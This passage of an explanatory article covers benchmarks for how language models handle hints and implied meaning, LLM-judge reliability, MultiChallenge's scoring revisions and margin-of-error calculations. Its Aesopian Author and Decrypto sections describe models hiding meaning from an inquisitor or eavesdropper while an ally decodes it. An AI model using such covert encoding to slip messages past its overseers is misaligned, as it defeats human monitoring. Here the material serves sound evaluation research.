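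#### When the models don't know that they share the stories

In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the stories, but in some games the researchers didn't tell them that they both did. The models could remember the last three rounds, so they might have worked this out from each other's clues.

| Model | Told about the partner? | Storytelling score | Clues that used a story | Reasoning showed awareness |
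|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 6.0 | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 4.8 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | No | 1.2 | 20% | 10% |

Neither model showed much sign of realising that the other knew the stories. Gemini kept using them anyway and scored slightly higher than before. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories in its prompt simply influenced its clues. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the storyteller had considered what its listeners knew.

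The prompt for these games warned that the stories were "relatively niche" and that other players might not know them, so avoiding the stories was reasonable and GPT-5's result is not as bad as it looks. The prompt for the other games named the partner and also suggested using the stories in clues that only the partner would understand. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of information and advice.

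### Attuned

Attuned sets in advance which listeners a hint is meant for. Two teams of two play on a scale from 0 to 100 between opposites, such as ephemeral and permanent. The sender sees a target number and gives a clue, and then a teammate and the opposing team each guess the number. Each team has its own ten stories, which the sender can use to help the teammate and confuse the opponents.

Ahuja and colleagues count a clue as successful if the teammate's guess is within 12.5 points of the target and closer to it than the opponents'. Over 105 games, the six models' clues succeeded between 29% and 37% of the time.

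A one-third success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a clue helped both teams equally, the teammate would be closer about half the time. If the closer guess fell within 12.5 points two-thirds of the time, the success rate would be one-third. Models could therefore get this result without favouring their teammates at all. Every team had stories, so we also can't tell whether the stories helped. The researchers had the impression that senders usually connected a clue with a story but misjudged how the teammate would interpret it.

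### The Aesopian Author

The hardest task is writing fiction under censorship. In one setting, a steam-powered empire forbids writing about the suffering of factory workers and encourages praise of its machines. The author has up to ten chances to publish a story that a critic reads as about the workers and an inquisitor reads as praise of the machines. If both recognise the banned topic, the author gets a strike, and three strikes end the game.

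Both readers are Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they have different information. The critic can reread everything the author has published, while the inquisitor has a profile of the author and a record of its own past verdicts. An author could therefore introduce a symbol in one innocent story and give it a meaning in later ones.

GPT-5 did best, averaging 2.2 successes in ten chances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually received its third strike after about six stories. Ahuja and colleagues don't expect even an ideal author to succeed ten times, since building up a hidden meaning takes several stories.

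GPT-5 averaged 3.67 successes when the profile described the author as loyal to the state and none when it described the author as disloyal, so the inquisitor's beliefs about the author greatly affected the results.

It's also doubtful how many of these successes were hints. In all of them, GPT-5 wrote texts such as dry official manuals instead of stories. The inquisitor saw nothing wrong with these, but the critic took them as parody, and in one case decided that the author was protesting against having to write them. GPT-5 may have intended that, or the critic may have found a meaning that wasn't there. A control author told to write only sincere propaganda still "succeeded" 0.4 times per game, so the rule *S* = *A* can't distinguish a planted meaning from a lucky misreading.

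### Would people understand the same clues?

All the listeners in Ahuja and colleagues' tests were models, and the study has no human comparison. A model may understand a clue only because it makes the same associations as the sender, and in Attuned the teammate was always a copy of the sender.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, recruited 708 people to write clues and guess numbers for 100 problems that used the same kind of scale as Attuned. "Early winter", for example, was a clue for 70 on a scale from hot to cold. Unlike Attuned, the task was purely cooperative, with one listener and nobody to exclude. When guessing from the best human clues, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people.

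They also had the model Qwen3 32B write clues, either after step-by-step reasoning alone or with an extra selection step. In the second method, the model generated 32 candidates and favoured those from which a simulated listener would be likely to guess the target. It weighted each candidate in proportion to P(clue | target) × P(target | clue), with the first term coming from the model as speaker and the second from the model as listener. The table gives the average distance between the listeners' guesses and the target, so lower is better.

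| Listener | Human clues | Qwen, step by step | Qwen, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 9.85 | 12.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama3 70B | 8.54 | 12.74 | 8.62 |
| People | 8.98 | 14.23 | 11.61 |

Qwen's selected clues beat the human ones when Qwen was the listener, but the human clues were better when people were the listeners. Part of this reversal comes from how each set was chosen. Qwen selected its clues by simulating a listener like itself, while people's guesses decided which human clue to keep for each problem. Still, an evaluator who used only Qwen as a listener would have concluded that Qwen gave better clues than people.

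These errors average 12 to 14 points, close to the 12.5-point limit for success in Attuned, so some failures in Attuned may be due to ordinary imprecision rather than an inability to exclude the opponents.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game in which Alice sends Bob hints about secret keywords while Eve tries to intercept them. Simple programs that choose related words from a table of word similarities play very well when Alice and Bob use the same table. When they use different tables and Alice picks from more than 128 words per keyword, most games end because Bob misunderstands her hints.

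The number and type of listeners also affect the score, so it doesn't measure the model alone. In the tournament, all the listeners guessed correctly on 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's clues. In three-player games against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, they did so on 91%. The three-player games had fewer listeners and fewer cards to choose from, and the two listeners probably interpreted clues similarly. A better test would mix people with models from several developers and report how often each kind of listener understood the clues.

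### Hinting outside a game

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they told players outright to hint, and that models might behave differently if they had to infer this goal. An assistant helping Maya reply in a group chat that includes the person the party is for would have to infer that it should be discreet.

Visual Allusions also scores two different failures the same way, giving the storyteller zero whether everyone understands or nobody does. With a surprise party, one failure is worse than the other. If Leo misses a hint, the speaker can repeat it, but if the guest of honour understands it, the surprise is ruined. Decrypto at least counts the two kinds of failure separately, as misunderstandings and interceptions.

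By default, the models in Visual Allusions remembered nothing from earlier rounds and wrote each clue in response to a single prompt, so most of these rounds also aren't conversations. When Ahuja and colleagues let models remember three rounds in the three-player games, the rate of obvious clues fell from 91% to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 92% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 93% to 90% for GPT-5. Some models evidently learned a little from seeing their clues fail.

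### Newer models

The models in Ahuja and colleagues' study date from 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a published rerun on newer ones. The closest later evidence comes from Kommers and colleagues, who tested six models. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave clues that were almost exactly as over-specific as those of the earlier-generation Qwen3.5-35B, so a newer version isn't necessarily subtler. However, all six models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Given how well Gemma did with the longer prompt, Kommers and colleagues expect that larger models could probably manage the task as it stands. They suggest making it harder by adding more decoy cards or telling the storyteller what the other players know.

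## Scoring conversations and deciding how many to run

In a hinting game, the evaluator can check which listeners understood the hint. But when Leo mentions his exam to Maya, a judge has to read her next message and decide whether it is good enough. The evaluator therefore has to choose what to score, who or what will score it, and which replies to accept.

### One turn or the whole conversation

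Turn-level scoring, which here means scoring the reply right after a hint, shows where a model went wrong and works well with a fixed history. But one reply may not show whether the model understood the hint. If Maya answers "Good luck!", she may have understood that Leo isn't coming, or she may be about to ask whether eight o'clock suits him.

Scoring the whole conversation settles this, because by the end Maya has either booked a table for tonight or not. It also suits qualities such as pacing and consistency. However, in a live conversation, Leo can be more direct after Maya misses a hint. Suppose he adds that the exam starts at eight in the morning, and finally says that he can't come. Maya drops the plan and the conversation ends well, although she missed the hint twice. To catch this, the evaluator can record when the model first acted on the refusal and how plainly Leo had spoken by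 then.

A paper can accurately report either the average score per turn or the share of conversations completed without a mistake, and the two can differ widely. If a model handles each turn correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes on different turns are unrelated, its average turn score is 95%, but it gets through ten turns without a mistake in only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of conversations.

### A person or an LLM judge

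People are the natural standard for implied meaning, since a hint works only if people would take it as one. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. An LLM judge can score thousands of replies cheaply, but it may miss the hint itself. If it reads Leo's exam as small talk, it will pass replies like "Shall I book for eight?", which the test is supposed to fail. Good results on other tasks are limited reassurance, because most benchmarks for LLM judges use simple questions and answers. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point this out in introducing RankJudge, a tool for generating harder benchmarks.

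*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares automatic scores with human ratings of everyday conversations. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains dialogues by professional script writers about tasks such as finding a personal trainer, cancelling a subscription or following a recipe. The researchers withheld one human-written turn at a time and had models write a replacement. Five annotators then saw both versions without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's version was a reasonable way to continue.

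The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of its dataset. The abstract reports more than 36,000 annotations on more than 30,000 turns. The main text describes 800 conversations with 9,203 turns, and 30,715 rated replies with five sets of ratings each, or about 153,600 sets in all. The 30,000 "turns" in the abstract therefore seem to be rated replies, most of them written by models.

The table shows how strongly each automatic method correlated with the human ratings.

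| Method | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, best of four prompts | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge, worst of four prompts | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Random forest combining the methods | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Embedding similarity, which measures how close two replies are after each is turned into a list of numbers, did better than the LLM judge on content and style but not on reasonableness. A random forest, a statistical model trained here to predict the human ratings from the other scores, did best. But its correlation with content ratings fell to 0.23 and 0.32 on two other datasets, below the best judge prompt's correlation on both.

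These results are weaker evidence against LLM judges than they look. Subasic and colleagues don't name the judge model, so a stronger one might do better. With three of the four printed prompts, the judge decides whether the two replies convey the same thing, and with the other, whether the reply seems natural and human. None of the prompts covers style directly. Still, giving the judge the annotators' instructions didn't help. The correlations were 0.36 for content, 0.21 for style and 0.08 for reasonableness. The reasonableness figures are low partly because annotators found nearly all the models' replies reasonable, which leaves little variation to predict.

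The human ratings are not a firm standard either. The paper calls them expert judgments, but the writers were the professionals in the field, and the annotators came through an agency. The annotators' agreement averaged a kappa of 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the ratings. The yes-or-no judge matched them 93% of the time when all five agreed. It matched their most common answer 80% of the time when three or four agreed, and 76% when only two did. People often disagree about hints, so a judge's average agreement with people probably overstates how well it scores hints.

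### One standard or several acceptable readings

UPHELD's content rating compares each reply with a single human-written reply, which can be unfair even when nothing is implied. In one dialogue, a user wants a trainer who is free on Thursdays. In the human-written reply, the assistant offers two trainers by name, but the model asks where the user lives. An annotator gave the model 2 out of 5 for content but called its reply reasonable. No model could have guessed the names, because the script writer had invented them.

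Subasic and colleagues argue that their dialogues mostly avoid this problem because they are about definite tasks. They had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 UPHELD turns and 100 open-ended questions, then judge whether the two had similar content. The replies matched 93% of the time for UPHELD and 74% for the open-ended questions. But this shows only that GPT-4o tends to write similar replies each time it is given such a task. A person might still reply differently, as happened in the trainer example.

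A single reference answer is even less suitable for scoring replies to hints. Maya could respond to Leo's refusal by suggesting Friday, just wishing him luck, or offering to bring him food. These replies share few words and little content. "Shall I book for eight?" and "Shall I book for Friday?" look very similar, but only the second acts on the refusal. Embeddings may therefore work well for scoring UPHELD but badly for scoring a test of implied meaning.

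A rubric can instead state what every good reply must do, such as treating tonight's invitation as declined. This allows for different wordings and kinds of help, but it still commits the evaluator to one reading of what Leo meant. If some people think he might come for a quick meal, the rubric should also accept "Would half an hour be all right?" But a rubric that accepts too many readings will pass almost any reply. To set a limit, evaluators can ask a group of people what Leo meant before testing any model, and accept each reading that a fair number of them share. They can then report separate scores for items with one common reading and items with several. A personalised rubric makes more sense for judging whether a particular user enjoyed the reply.

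### MultiChallenge: repairing a benchmark

The company Scale AI has had to revise the scoring of its own benchmark. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, introduced 273 conversations with fixed histories of up to ten turns. Only the model's reply to the last message counts. The conversations fall into four categories:

- *Instruction retention* (69 conversations). A user planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
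- *Inference memory* (113). A user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.
- *Reliable versioned editing* (41). A user revises a schedule several times, then refers back to an earlier version.
- *Self-coherence* (50). The model has said that an e-reader needs to be registered after it connects to Wi-Fi. The user then suggests that the only step left is choosing a book.

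Inference memory comes closest to implied meaning, because the user never asks the model to take the allergy into account.

The researchers first gave an LLM judge the whole conversation and general criteria for passing. It agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. They then had people write a yes-or-no question for each item, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts, and gave the judge just that question and the final reply. Agreement rose to 94%. The judge no longer had to work out that a nut allergy mattered, because the question's writer had already done so. These questions still need care, because according to the paper "yes" means a pass, but a "yes" to the question about nuts must mean a fail.

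Agreement of 94% is good, both against the original judge's 37% and against a judge that fails every reply. The six models tested passed about 23% of the items on average, so failing every reply would have agreed with people about 77% of the time. The original judge must have passed more than half of the replies that people failed to score as low as 37%.

Better scoring took trained raters an average of 74 minutes per item, even when they started from a conversation drafted by language models. For 273 items, that comes to about 335 hours.

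#### The 2026 revision

*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) announced further repairs in March 2026. Scale replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and revised about 54 tasks, a fifth of the original set. The revisions tightened the yes-or-no questions and removed edge cases in which several replies could plausibly be right. Agreement between the judge and people rose by more than five percentage points.

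Gupta and Siegel don't report how often the new system agrees with people. The old system's agreement had probably fallen from 94% as newer models wrote replies that its questions didn't cover. Otherwise, the new system would have to be almost perfect. Changing the judge and the questions together also makes it hard to tell which change helped more.

Removing the edge cases makes scores more reliable, but it also makes the test less like conversation. BIG-bench's contributors similarly dropped implicatures they considered ambiguous. This is probably worthwhile for a benchmark of memory and editing, but a test of hints could lose much of what the evaluator wanted to study.

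#### What the current scores can be compared with

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the original six models with 41.4%. In March the highest score was 65.7%, and Gupta and Siegel wondered whether about 66% might be a ceiling for current methods. Models have since exceeded that, and the top scores on the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, are 82.0% for GPT 6.1 Sol, 78.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 75.5% for Muse Spark.

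These scores are best compared with those of other models tested on the revised tasks with the same judge. The 41.4% came from human ratings on the original tasks, so the difference of about 40 points reflects both real progress and changes to the test. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also kept only conversations that at least three of the original six models failed, which lowered those models' scores by design. Even scores on the same leaderboard may not be fully comparable, because the announcement mentions rerunning only the latest models.

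None of these scores measures how often a model succeeds in ordinary conversation, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult. The overall score also hides large differences between categories. In March, Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% on inference memory, while no model scored above 57.5% on versioned editing. In an older result on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56% without extended reasoning and 37% with the maximum amount. A technical problem seems at least as likely as a real loss of ability, so the replies themselves are worth checking.

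### How much chance can change a score

A benchmark is a sample of the conversations that its authors could have written. If a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* independent items, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of the 191 points in ProactBench that come after the user's task is done. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.372 × 0.628 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. Harfi and colleagues calculated nearly the same interval, from 30.4% to 44.0%, by repeatedly resampling the scored points.

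PILAPS's television dialogues give much less precise results. Each language has 60 items across three tasks, and the reported scores are consistent with 20 items per task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 85% on English irony, which gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.16, or 16 percentage points. This puts the upper limit above 100%, because the normal approximation works poorly for so few items. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 64% to 95%.

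Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95% on the same task, a lead of 10 points, or two items out of 20. Suppose Gemini got both of these right, DeepSeek got both wrong, and the models did equally well on the other 18. If the two models were equally good, each disputed item would be like a coin toss, and one model or the other would win both half the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Gemini is better. Each score averages three wordings of the question, but rewording a question about the same joke doesn't add a new item to the test. Cao and colleagues account for this by grouping all the answers to the same item in their statistical analysis.

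An evaluator can use the same formula to decide how many items a test needs. The margin is widest at 50%, where about 100 items give a margin of 10 points, 400 give 5 points and 1,100 give 3 points. Comparing two models takes more items than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 85% and 95%, an evaluator needs about 140 items per model if the models answer different items. Fewer may be enough if both models answer the same items, since an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

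Checking whether two scores' intervals overlap is a common but overly strict test of whether the scores differ. On MultiChallenge, Muse Spark is 6.4 points behind GPT 6.1 Sol, and the published margins are 4.1 and 4.2 points. The intervals overlap, so Scale Labs' ranking rule would give the models the same rank. But the margin for the difference between two independent scores is √(4.1² + 4.2²) ≈ 5.9 points, slightly less than the gap. If the published margins are right, GPT 6.1 Sol is probably ahead.

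#### Turns from the same conversation

All these calculations assume that items are independent, but turns from the same conversation aren't. If Maya misses Leo's refusal on the third turn, she will probably still be planning dinner on the fourth and fifth. Scoring all three turns would count essentially the same mistake three times. Conversations built from the same scenario can also have this problem, because they share a hidden goal and clues.

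If each group of related items contains *k* scored replies, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of items is roughly:

effective *n* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose an evaluator can score 200 replies and *ρ* is 0.3. Ten replies from each of 20 conversations give about as much information as 54 independent replies, while two from each of 100 conversations give about as much as 154. It is therefore usually better to run more conversations than to score more turns in each, unless the test is about what happens late in a conversation.

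ProactBench has only about one scored point after completion per conversation, so repeated scenarios are a bigger concern than repeated turns. The conversations come from 25 scenarios, with nearly eight of these points per scenario. If *ρ* were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the 191 points would carry as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 7 percentage points to about 10.

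#### Repeated runs

A model can also answer the same message differently each time, and Laban and colleagues' unreliability score measures this variation. You can't tell from a single run whether a model always solves the same two-thirds of the tasks or solves every task two-thirds of the time. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 68% to 67% on a single attempt, but Claude leads by 58% to 53% when a model must succeed in all three attempts. A user who depends on the same kind of help every day may care more about the three-attempt score.

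Repeated runs don't replace new items. If *B* is the variance between items, *W* is the variance between runs of the same item, and each of *n* items gets *r* runs, the variance of the average score is:

*B* ÷ *n* + *W* ÷ (*n* × *r*)

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. This may explain some surprisingly small margins of error on the MultiChallenge leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, scores 60.6% with a margin of 0.4 points, although about 270 items would normally give a margin of about 6. Scale Labs doesn't explain how it calculates the margins, but one that small probably reflects only variation between runs.

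Harfi and colleagues sampled each model once per scored point, then ran two of the models three times as a check. Their overall scores varied by less than 1.6 points, so for those models the choice of scenarios probably adds more uncertainty than the randomness of the replies. Evaluators can't assume the same for live conversations. To check, they need to rerun the whole conversation, including the simulated user, because regenerating only the last reply would miss differences that began earlier.

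### A checklist for published results

1. Find out what counts as a success: one reply, the last reply, every reply or the final outcome. If the user could repeat a hint, check how obvious it had become before the model got credit.
2. Look for evidence that people understand the hint as the evaluator intended, and check what happened to items on which they disagreed.
3. Check how often the judge agrees with people on this kind of item. Compare that figure with the agreement a judge would get by always giving the most common verdict.
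4. See whether the rubric came before the replies, and whether another company's model gives a similar ranking when used as the judge.
5. Count the separate scenarios as well as the scored turns. Be wary of a narrow margin based on many turns from a few conversations.
6. Compare the gap between two models with the margin for the difference, preferably using their results on the same items.
7. Check how many times each conversation was run, and whether the margin covers the choice of items as well as the variation between runs.
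8. Before comparing an old score with a new one, make sure that the tasks, judge and prompts are the same.
9. Read some of the failed replies. A low score may come from a formatting problem or an unfair rubric.
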